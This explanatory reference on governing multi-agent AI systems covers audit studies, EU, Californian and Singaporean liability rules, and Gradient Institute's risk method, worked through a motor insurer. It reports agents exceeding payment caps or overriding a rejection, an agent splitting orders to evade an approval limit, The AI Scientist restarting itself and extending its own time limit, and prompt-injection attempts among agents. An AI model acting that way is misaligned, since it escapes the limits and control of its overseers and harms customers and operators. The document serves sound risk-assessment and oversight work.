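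The auditor examined 100 traces, 44 of which contained the failure that the workplace was built to expose. It found all 44, and 80 of its 81 findings passed the citation check. With a short free-text prompt instead of the strict format, the same model also reported problems in all 44, but only 42 of its 87 findings passed. The strict format made findings much easier to check but did not help the auditor spot more of the planned failures. The task was easier than finding the one decisive error in an arbitrary failed run, because the auditor could compare each trace with the company's rules.

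The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without the planned failure, and at least some of these problems were real. In one trace, an agent promised a customer a price freeze it could not grant, and a later agent told the customer the freeze was in place. The choice of model also matters a good deal. Grok 4.20, in the same role, reported problems in only 18 of the 44 traces, because it often gave its verdict before its searches had returned.

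### Testing the repairs

A repair agent then changed each workplace according to the auditor's plan, and another agent reviewed the changes. Neither could replace the models, simplify the task or alter the scoring. Ma and colleagues ran each repaired workplace on 20 new cases, and the original failure recurred in 3 of the 100 runs.

All 100 runs behind that figure used GPT-5.6 Sol, while the earlier rates came from ten models. GPT-5.6 Sol was among those ten only in the compensation workplace, where it broke the cap in two of six runs. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, were tested in all five workplaces, so they give a rough baseline for comparison.

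| Workplace | The two other OpenAI models, before repair | GPT-5.6 Sol, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | 8 of 12 | 0 of 20 |
| Outage report | 0 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Discount request | 5 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Confidential records | 9 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| Contract review | 9 of 48 chose the wrong reviewer | 0 of 20 approved a defective contract |

There is good evidence that two of the repairs work. In the compensation workplace, software now adds up what the customer has received before any agent can pay. In the records workplace, each request now includes the employee's identity and permissions, and software rejects requests without them. In the outage workplace, comparable models had not blamed the supplier even before the repair, so the test could hardly show an improvement. The repair to the discount workplace made no visible difference, apparently because the company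 still had no single authoritative record of the decision. Even zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

A repair can also make a system safe by making it less useful. The repaired contract workplace correctly referred all 20 contracts to a person, because all 20 were defective, but a system that never approved anything would have scored just as well. In the records workplace, an answer counted as useful if it contained one relevant keyword. In one run, software rejected three badly formed requests to the specialist, and the assistant answered from a public directory instead.

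New audits of the 100 runs produced 30 further findings. Ma and colleagues judged 14 to be related risks, 14 operational faults and two unproven. In the compensation workplace, some agents made a payment on their own authority after the finance agent had rejected it, and the total still stayed below $40. In the outage workplace, a new check blocked a well-supported report, and Ma and colleagues fixed this by adding an independent check of the evidence. An operator that tested only for the original failure would have missed both problems.

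### How much the rates can tell an operator

These percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules in real companies. Ma and colleagues built each workplace to make one failure possible and easy to observe, often with incentives that favoured it. All 480 main outage runs also used the same outage, and all 240 main contract runs used the same contract, so a different outage or contract could have given quite different results.

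The figures for single models are especially uncertain because each model had only 6 to 24 runs in each workplace. A model that broke the cap in two of six runs could have a true rate between about 10% and 70%. The tests included no models from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

The study also relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the customer, judged many of the results, audited the traces and ran the repaired workplaces. Any consistent error by the model could therefore affect several stages. This matters more for the discount and confidential-data results, which depend on the model's judgement, than for the payment totals, the official causes and the choice of reviewer, which came directly from the simulation's records.

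Comparisons within a workplace are more informative than the rates themselves. The false conclusion was identical whether it came from an intern or a vice-president, so the colleague's position is the only likely explanation for the difference in blame. The study also shows that these failures can occur without an attacker and are not limited to one unusual model. Four of the five occurred with all ten models, and false blame of the supplier occurred with six.

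Microsoft has published the toolkit, so an operator can build a similar test around its own rules. The insurer could simulate claims in which a garage asks for more money after the first payment, and count how many exceed 5,000 euros without reaching a member of staff. It should also include plenty of legitimate requests, to see how many a new limit would delay.

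## Who answers for the damage: rules in the EU, California and Singapore

In one run of Microsoft's compensation workplace, five agents each paid a customer an amount within their own limits, but the total exceeded the company's cap. The trace showed which agent had made each payment, but not who should answer for the breach. After a failure like this, an investigator has to find out which agent caused the harm, on whose authority it acted, and who must pay for the damage or answer for it.

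These questions can lead to different parties. Suppose a customer of the motor insurer needs a repair that costs 3,800 euros. The garage network's agent leaves out a part and quotes 3,000. The assessment agent accepts the quote, the payment agent sends the customer 3,000 euros as a final settlement, and the customer has to pay the remaining 800. Nobody on the insurer's staff sees the claim, because it is below 5,000 euros. The error began with an agent acting for the garage network, and agents acting for the insurer failed to catch it. But the customer has a contract only with the insurer, so will ask the insurer for the money.

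Better traces mainly help to find the cause of the damage. Automated tools still often identify the wrong step as the cause, and even a perfect tool could not determine whom the customer should sue.

### Diffuse causation

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the act. By this test, all three agents caused the 800-euro loss, because a correct quote, or a refusal by either of the insurer's agents, would have prevented it.

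The test breaks down when many actors contribute and no single step is decisive, a problem known as diffuse causation. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, any one voter could have switched without changing the result, so by this test no vote caused the victory. Bisconti and colleagues expect similar failures in groups of dozens to hundreds of agents, where "no single failure dominates" and each agent may look correct on its own.

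Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test with a scale:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make this actor's choice decisive. An actor that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

If five of the winner's supporters in the 11–0 vote had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it by switching sides. So *k* is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 for each member of the majority, so each has a degree of 1. The five voters on the losing side have a degree of 0.

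The same calculation works for agents. If three checkers decide by majority vote and all approve a bad claim, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because its vote would be decisive only if one of the others changed. If they approve the claim 2–1, the two that voted for it each have a degree of 1.

Adding checks does not always dilute responsibility. If any one of ten checks could have stopped a wrong payment and all ten failed, each failure was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same applies to the insurer's chain, where any of the agents could have prevented the 800-euro loss. Responsibility is diluted when the contributions add up to more than was needed to cause the harm.

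### Why courts do not simply apply the formula

The formula does not account for whether an agent did anything wrong. In the compensation run, the agents paid $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15, a total of $65 against a cap of $40. No agent could have prevented the breach alone, since even without the $20 payment the total would have been $45. But each agent could have prevented it by withholding its payment if one particular other payment had also not been made. All five therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although the total did not exceed the cap until the last two payments. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

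The formula also cannot be used to divide damages between parties, because the degrees need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 for the six winning voters in the 6–5 election, and to about 1.8 for the 11 voters in the 11–0 election. The formula ignores the size of each contribution as well. If two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch, and either load alone would have broken it, each has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would give 0.9 and 0.1 in this case.

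Courts also have to consider whether the victim will get any money. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which might suggest that each should pay $50. But under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American law, the owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

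Finally, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an actor could have expected given what it knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, adds that in legal arguments, what the actor should have known may matter more than what the actor did know. A doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects may still be to blame.

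The insurer's blame can vary in the same way. Suppose one quote in 50 is too low, and accepting a low quote always leads to a loss. The degree of blame for accepting a quote unchecked is then 0.02. If the garage network had announced a new layout the night before, and half the quotes in a new layout usually contain errors, the figure would be 0.5, even though the act and the 800-euro loss are the same. A court would ask what the insurer's staff should have known, whatever information its software had.

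### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new rules on defective products are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They come from the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive now explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

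Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other states had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's overview, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive generally gives a person no claim against a private company until national law implements it, so customers in late states may have to wait to bring one.

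The 1985 rules still cover products that reached the market before the changeover. But a substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An agent that an operator launched in November could therefore later fall under the new rules.

Several provisions matter especially for agents that work together. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a manufacturer cannot rely only on tests of its agent working alone. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

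Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for another firm's software if it allows a defective component to connect to its product. Components include digital services that the product needs for one of its functions. The insurer's assessment agent cannot price a repair without a quote, so a court might treat the garage network's agent as a component of the insurer's system. The insurer also arranged the connection between the two agents, whereas only making it technically possible would not be enough for liability. Courts have not yet decided how far this reasoning extends to agents.

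The evidence rules address the imbalance between a customer and a software company. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in a form the claimant can understand. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a case is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can contest these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, according to Reed Smith.

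These rules apply only to the parties in the lawsuit. The European Parliament and Council left disclosure by third parties to national law. If a customer sued only the insurer, the directive would not help the customer obtain the garage network's half of the trace.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person may claim the whole amount from any of them, and the firm that pays can seek a contribution from the others. Suppose an injury costs 30,000 euros, and national law would ultimately assign 20,000 to the maker of an agent and 10,000 to the maker of a component. If the component maker goes bankrupt, the injured person can still collect the full 30,000 from the agent maker. No contract can limit the injured person's rights, but a manufacturer can agree beforehand not to seek a contribution from a small software supplier.

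None of this would help the customer recover the 800 euros, because the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any of these. If the agent had left a damaged brake out of the quote and the customer had crashed as a result, the injury would be a type of damage the directive covers. The customer would still have to show that the software was defective, and the defendant could argue that a wrong quote is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

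### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm. Authorities can fine companies that break its rules, but the Act creates no right to compensation. It divides most duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It may be a different company from the developer that trained the underlying model. The deployer uses the system professionally and is roughly what this reference calls the operator.

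The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its design, and build in logging and ways for people to oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). But the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk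 of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026).

The insurer built its own system on another company's model, so it is probably both provider and deployer. But its system is probably not high-risk, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not the handling of motor claims. If so, most of the duties above would not apply to the insurer.

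Even for high-risk systems, the Act's division of duties fits a single system better than two systems that interact. The insurer and the garage network would each have duties for their own agents. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with their component suppliers, but it does not assign responsibility for what independent agents do in combination.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

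Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument under ordinary law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

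Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another person or company was partly at fault. In California, the insurer could not refuse to pay on the grounds that its assessment agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that the garage network was at fault.

The law therefore stops a company from blaming its own software, but not from blaming another company. It also leaves room for a defendant to accept responsibility for its agent but claim that nobody could have foreseen what several agents would do together. Published experiments on price fixing and sabotage among agents should make that claim harder to defend, at least for similar failures.

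### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

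Singapore's advice on accountability is more practical than the European and Californian rules. It recommends dividing responsibilities among people inside the organisation, such as managers, product teams and security staff, and outside parties, such as model developers and tool suppliers. It also advises organisations to decide which actions need human approval, and to check that people do not simply approve whatever an agent proposes.

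The insurer's customer could not sue for a breach of this framework. A court can still treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though its weight depends on the country and the case.

### Who pays the 800 euros

The customer's best claim is probably under the insurance policy. If the policy promises the full cost of the repair, the insurer owes the missing 800 euros, whichever agent made the mistake. The European Parliament and Council did not change such contractual claims. The insurer might reply that the customer accepted a final settlement, and whether a settlement based on a wrong quote is binding would then depend on national law.

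The insurer would next turn to the garage network. If their contract requires the network to honor its quotes, the insurer may recover the money or have the repair done at the quoted price. Without such a clause, the insurer might have to prove that the network was careless, and many legal systems restrict claims for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The network could also argue that the insurer should have compared the quote with past repairs.

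Few people go to court over 800 euros. If one claim in 100 went wrong in this way, 300 customers a year would lose 240,000 euros in total, and most might never discover the error. Legal liability gives the insurer little reason to prevent losses that nobody notices, so the risk assessment has to include them.

### The dispute over who should pay

Supporters of joint liability argue that victims should not have to work out what happened inside a system that its own operators may not understand. Critics reply that a firm with a minor part in the harm may have to pay all the damages because it is the only one with money. To avoid that risk, a large firm might refuse to let its agents deal with those of small suppliers. California compromises in injury cases by making defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, while each pays only its own share of the damages for pain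 and suffering.

Making the deployer liable is simpler. The deployer chose the agent, decided what it may do and profits from its work. But a small company may be unable to examine the model it relies on, and when agents interact, there are several deployers. Businesses may also shift losses to the principal. In October 2026, according to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. Those customers are probably the least able to check what the agent will do.

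The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed another principle: put the cost on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Suppose the garage network could prevent nearly all low quotes by checking its list of parts, at a cost of 10,000 euros a year. The insurer could achieve the same by having staff review all 30,000 quotes at five euros each, or 150,000 euros a year. Either check would be worth paying for to avoid losses of 240,000 euros, but making the network liable would prevent them at a fifteenth of the cost. To apply this principle, a court has to know these costs, which firms have reasons to misstate and which change with the technology. Preventing some failures also takes more than one firm.

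Others think existing law is enough. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output, including in some cases the new product rules do not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

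The AI Act alone is a weak basis for this view, because it does not compensate victims. Contract law is a better basis and may well be enough for the insurer's customer. It does much less for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. The new product rules would not have helped Hugging Face, since they compensate only natural persons. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

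Joint liability and Calabresi's principle are compatible. Joint liability determines whom a victim can claim from, and the cost of prevention can then guide how the firms divide the compensation among themselves. The insurer and the garage network could agree on that division now, while they can still compare the costs calmly.

### The insurer's accountability map

With a name in every row, the insurer's map might look like this:

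| Part of the system | Who answers | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Head of customer service | The file matches the customer's account and photographs |
| Assessment agent | Head of claims | The decision and the amount follow the policy |
| Payment agent | Finance director | Only approved payments leave the bank |
| Garage network's agent | A named manager at the network | Quotes are complete and in the agreed format |
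| Intake to assessment | Head of claims | Unclear files go back before assessment |
| Assessment to garage network | Head of claims | Requests contain only the data needed for the repair |
| Garage network to assessment | Head of claims | Incomplete or unusual quotes do not pass |
| Assessment to payment | Finance director | Provisional findings do not trigger payments |
| Combined output | Chief operating officer | The right customer receives the right amount |

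The receiving side owns most handoffs because it can refuse bad work. The sender owns the request to the garage network and must answer for what it discloses, because it cannot take customer data back. Each handoff has only one owner so that two managers cannot each leave a check to the other.

In the 800-euro case, the network's manager answers for the missing part and the head of claims for accepting the quote. The chief operating officer answers for the customer's loss and can repay it without waiting for the other two to agree on the cause. The officer needs a budget for such repayments and the power to stop all three of the insurer's agents, or he or she would take the blame for a system he or she could not control.

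The map does not transfer legal liability to the people it names. It does not bind the customer, and it cannot bind the garage network without a contract. That contract should state who pays when a quote is too low, how much notice the network gives before changing its format, and what records each firm keeps and shares.

Someone also needs to be responsible for changes to the shared model, because a change can alter all three of the insurer's agents overnight. The chief operating officer is the natural choice, since no single department would see the full effect.

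Some rows may have no possible owner. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation can control. For example, if 30 insurers' agents all dispute their quotes in the same hour, none of the insurers can answer for the jam. The insurer should leave the owner field in that row blank, because a name would suggest a control that does not exist, and decide whether it can accept the risk.

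## The Australian framework: carrying out an assessment from start to finish

The accountability map shows who is accountable for each part of the insurer's system, but those people still have to find out what could go wrong, test for it and decide whether to launch. Two reports by Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, offer a method for doing this, and both were supported by the Australian government. The July 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers agents within a single organisation. Their August 2026 report covers agents that operate across organisations, and is the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

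### Six failure modes and the demand for valid tests

The 2025 report describes six failure modes. Cascading reliability failures, monoculture collapse and conformity bias are its names for cascades, for mistakes that similar models share and for deference to other agents. The remaining three, with the report's invented examples, are:

- Communication failures: agents lose or misread information. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A second agent tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout.
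- Deficient theory of mind: an agent misjudges what another agent knows or will do. A stock agent orders large numbers of a suddenly popular games console, while a pricing agent raises the price so far that nobody buys them.
- Mixed motives: agents pursue separate goals at the organisation's expense. A stock agent gets round a $10,000 approval limit by splitting large orders into orders of $9,999.

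Much of the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues is about validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. They distinguish five kinds, and the insurer could fall short on any of them. Its sample claims might leave out hail damage or foreign cars (content validity). Good scores on the sample might not match the results of proper audits (criterion validity). If the insurer counts a payment as correct whenever staff approve it, it is partly measuring how carefully staff check (construct validity). Agents that behave well in a simulation may behave differently with real garages (external validity). The insurer also has to consider who would suffer if it launched the agents because of a misleading test (consequential validity).

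The six failure modes come from the agents and their interactions. An invalid test fails to reveal these failures but does not cause them. *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' short web page introducing the report, mistakenly gives a lack of validity as the cause.

Because no single test is valid enough, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. The operator first runs the agents in simplified simulations, then in a realistic but isolated copy of the working environment. Next, the operator runs a small live pilot with extra supervision, and finally puts the agents into full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the operator should find out why before going further.

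### Who can apply each control

The 2026 report adds controls to the chain that leads from risk factor to failure mode to consequence. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage afterwards. Both depend on foundations such as identities and logs, and assurance activities check whether the controls work. For each control, Reid and colleagues then ask who can apply it.

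The insurer can order a check on its own assessment agent right away, but if the garage network's quotes don't state whether they include tax, it needs the network to change them. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three tiers, based on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and share some infrastructure. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system.

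The operator's reach shrinks from tier to tier, which puts four practices under strain:

| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing an outcome to an agent and its principal | One organisation can log everything | Each firm holds part of the record | The other agent may have no verifiable identity |
| Authorisation: making sure agents act within their mandate | The operator sets and withdraws all permissions | A deal may bind both firms before anyone can withdraw it | The operator controls only its own agents' permissions |
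| Oversight: seeing what agents do and stepping in | Staff can inspect and stop every agent | Staff need the other firms' help to see the whole | Staff may not know whom to contact |
| Evaluation: testing whether the system is fit for use | The operator can test the complete system | Firms must test together or simulate one another | The other agents are unknown, and tests go out of date |

An organisation's choices, such as keeping its agents off the open internet, normally determine its tier, whatever the agents' ability. If it connects them to strangers, Reid and colleagues see two main options. It can restrict the agents to narrow tasks and few tools, or give them more freedom but require them to deal only with agents that meet a voluntary standard. The second option depends on registers of identity and reputation that hardly exist yet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security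 researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 90 agents each, so a reputation score based on the number of favourable reviews would mean little there.

### When the customer sends an agent

A system can also move to a higher tier without any decision by its operator. Suppose the insurer builds its intake agent to talk to people, and a customer then asks an AI browser to file a claim. The system now includes an agent that the insurer does not control. The same happens if a supplier replaces the person who answers its emails with an agent.

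The difference matters even if the customer is honest. A person whose claim is refused might rephrase it once or twice, whereas an agent could try 50 versions overnight and keep the one that works. The agent could also pass on hostile text from elsewhere. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

A logged-in customer who has accepted terms of use could count as part of a federated system if the insurer can rely on those terms. But an agent can log in without disclosing that it is an agent, and agents increasingly pass CAPTCHAs. The insurer should therefore test its intake agent against other agents and treat this link as open.

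### Identities, logs and shutdown

Reid and colleagues recommend that each running copy of an agent have its own lasting identity, linked to a named person who answers for it. The model's name is not enough, because ten copies of the assessment agent would be indistinguishable in the records. Agents also should not borrow an employee's password or share one account. If an agent serves several principals, the log must also show which principal each task was for.

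A log of the whole chain records each action, handoff and intermediate result, with enough context to reconstruct what happened. Recording how an agent interpreted its input also helps. If the insurer's log contained "total 2,000 euros, tax not included" next to a quote that included tax, an investigator would find the double tax almost immediately.

When two firms each keep part of a log, each can sign its part with a cryptographic key so that it can't change the record later without detection. The signature proves only that the firm vouches for the record, not that the event took place. The two parts can be matched only if both firms use the same identities for agents and claims.

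Permissions have to change while work is under way. In an example from the 2026 report, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing.

Stopping an agent is harder if it can start helpers. Suppose the assessment agent starts three helpers to look up parts, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, and an order that stops only the first leaves 39 running. Reid and colleagues call for recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the order to all the helpers below it. Time limits are a useful backup because a helper that the order doesn't reach will still expire. A cap on the number of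 helpers limits what they can do in the meantime.

Agents must not be able to change these limits themselves. The 2025 report quotes an account of The AI Scientist, an agent that ran research experiments. In one run it wrote code that kept restarting itself until a person intervened. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making them faster.

### Mapping the insurer's system

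The insurer's assessment starts with a drawing of every agent and every route by which one can affect another:

- The customer, or the customer's agent, sends an account and photographs to the intake agent. This link is open.
- The intake agent passes the claim file to the assessment agent. Governance is singular.
- The assessment agent and the garage network's agent exchange repair details, quotes and disputes. Governance is federated, provided the two firms have agreed rules for their agents. A contract that covers only hourly rates leaves the link close to open.
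- The assessment agent sends approved amounts to the payment agent. Governance is singular.
- All three of the insurer's agents send exceptions to the same member of staff. They also write to one claims database, so they can affect one another without exchanging messages.

At this point the insurer can ask whether each step needs an agent, because Reid and colleagues list a fixed workflow as the first control against cascades. The companies they consulted, which included insurers, mostly kept their customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, often with only one agent active at a time. Sending an approved sum to the right account requires no judgement, so the insurer could replace its payment agent with ordinary software. The assessment below assumes that the insurer keeps the agent but has software enforce the limits.

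Several risk factors are visible before any test. The three agents share a model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. Parts of the claim file are free text, and no agent compares the final payment with the customer's original account. The insurer and the garage network may define "total" differently. The network gains from high quotes, and money is hard to recover once it has left the bank. The insurer could run for years with all of these factors and have no failure, but assessors can use them to decide where to look for problems.

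### Tracing a cascade

Suppose the layout of the quotes changes overnight, and the assessment agent starts treating totals that already include tax as pre-tax amounts. It adds 20% tax again and approves a payment of 2,400 euros for a correct quote of 2,000. No one checks the figure at any handoff. The payment agent sends the approved amount, and staff don't see it because it is below 5,000 euros. Whoever receives the extra money may not complain.

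The insurer handles 30,000 claims over 250 working days, or 120 a day. An extra 400 euros on each claim would cost it 48,000 euros in a single day, almost all of the 50,000 euros it is prepared to lose in a year.

The obvious remedy is a fixed format with separate fields for the net price, the tax and the total, and software that rejects a quote if the figures don't add up. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff. It should catch most layout changes, but it cannot help if the network enters a tax-inclusive price in the net field and then adds tax again.

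A second check could compare quotes with the recent cost of similar repairs, but it would miss most of these errors if it looked at each quote separately. If normal quotes vary around the usual cost with a standard deviation of 25%, a quote that is 20% too high doesn't stand out. The average of 25 quotes varies much less, with a standard deviation of 25% ÷ √25 = 5%, so the insurer could check quotes in blocks of 25 and stop payments if a block averages more than 15% above the usual cost.

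If quotes vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, a normal block exceeds that limit 0.13% of the time, so the insurer would get one or two false alarms among its 1,200 blocks a year. A block in which every quote is 20% too high exceeds the limit 84% of the time. If the insurer holds payments until their block passes, customers wait at most about an hour and 40 minutes longer, and most of the wrong payments are never made. The alarm would also go off if the price of parts rose generally, which the insurer would want to know about.

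### Tracing a resource conflict

The three agents compete for the time of the staff member who decides exceptions. Suppose this person can handle 40 cases a day and normally receives 30. After a hailstorm the agents send 60 a day, and by the end of a five-day week 100 cases are waiting, or two and a half days' work.

Each agent has a reason to push its own cases forward. The intake agent has a target for opening files quickly, so it marks its questions as urgent. When the other agents' cases are delayed, they do the same, until the label no longer shows which cases are urgent. A suspicious payment may then wait behind dozens of questions about blurred photographs. The 2025 report's stock example involves a similar contest, in which the agent starts marking every order as "critical".

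Until the insurer has more reviewers, software should rank the cases by amount and waiting time and ignore the agents' own labels. Reid and colleagues also advise setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the workload exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important work or bring in more people.

A short queue can be misleading, since a tired reviewer may approve everything. The insurer can test for this by slipping known bad claims into the queue, say ten a month, and counting how many the reviewer approves.

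### Choosing the tests

A simulation can show how often the assessment agent adds tax twice, but the real rate may be higher. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles live use. Suppose the insurer picks a factor of 5. If it finds no double tax in *n* independent simulated claims, it can be about 95% confident that the simulated rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. The yearly loss in live use could then be as high as

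5 × (3 ÷ *n*) × 30,000 × 400 euros = 180,000,000 ÷ *n* euros

To bring the possible loss down to 50,000 euros, the insurer needs 3,600 simulated claims without an error. After 1,000 such claims, the possible loss would still be 180,000 euros. A safety factor of 10 would double the number of claims needed, and Reid and colleagues give no rule for choosing the factor. The claims should also cover many quote layouts, including some the network has never used, because 3,600 successes with the current layout would show little about how the network handles a new one.

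The simulation is also a good place to test how well the agents understand one another. Reid and colleagues suggest having an agent predict what another will do, then comparing the prediction with what happens. For example, before each quote arrives, the assessment agent could state whether it expects the price to include tax. Frequent wrong predictions would expose the misunderstanding before it costs any money.

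In the isolated environment, the insurer and the network connect test versions of their agents and deliberately introduce faults. They swap two columns, leave out a part, delay a reply, send a quote twice and hide an instruction to approve the claim in the text of a quote. The insurer also lets a simulated customer's agent resubmit a rejected claim repeatedly. Finally, it issues the stop order while the assessment agent has helpers running, and counts what is still active a minute later.

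The pilot could cover 1,500 real claims. Staff could check every payment at five euros each, for a total cost of 7,500 euros. But Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision can hide poor coordination between agents, because people quietly repair it. The insurer should therefore go back to its normal checks for the last 500 claims and audit the results afterwards.

After the launch, the insurer has to repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes a model or a prompt. It also has to repeat them if the garage network changes its agent, but it will learn of the change only if the contract requires the network to give notice.

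### The decision

To judge consequences, the 2025 report suggests asking how far the harm could spread, how fast, whether anyone can reverse it and what else it could set off. Overpayments cause harm quickly, but some of the money can be recovered. A leaked policy file affects fewer people, but nobody can undo the leak. Quotes with missing parts harm customers slowly, and the customers may never notice.

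| Risk | Main control | Owner | Stopping rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread quotes lead to overpayment | Software checks that price and tax match the total | Head of claims | Stop payments if 25 quotes average 15% above normal | Pilot after 3,600 clean test claims |
| Missing parts leave customers short | Insurer compares each settlement with the final repair bill | Chief operating officer | Stop automatic settlements after three shortfalls in a week | Pilot only if the insurer repays shortfalls |
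| Exceptions overwhelm the reviewer | Software ranks cases | Chief operating officer | Slow the intake agent when 40 cases are waiting | Pilot with a second reviewer on call |
| Customer data reaches the garage network | Software sends only the fields needed for the repair | Head of claims | Cut the link after any other disclosure | Pilot |
| A customer's agent manipulates a claim | Intake agent can only open files and ask questions | Head of customer service | Send the third version of any claim to staff | Pilot |
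| Agents keep working after a stop | Recursive shutdown, and a fresh approval for each payment | Finance director | Withdraw all passwords if a helper is active after one minute | No pilot until a drill succeeds |
| Many insurers jam the network's agent | Staff telephone garages | Nobody for the jam; head of claims for the response | Stop sending requests after two hours without a reply | Accept |

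The insurer should therefore run the pilot once it has met these conditions, but postpone the full launch until the garage network agrees to list tax separately, announce changes in advance, provide a test agent and keep matching records. If the network refuses, the insurer can have staff check every quote for 150,000 euros a year. That is less than the 360,000 euros that double tax and missing parts could together cost the insurer and its customers.

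### FMEA, STPA and the Berkeley profile

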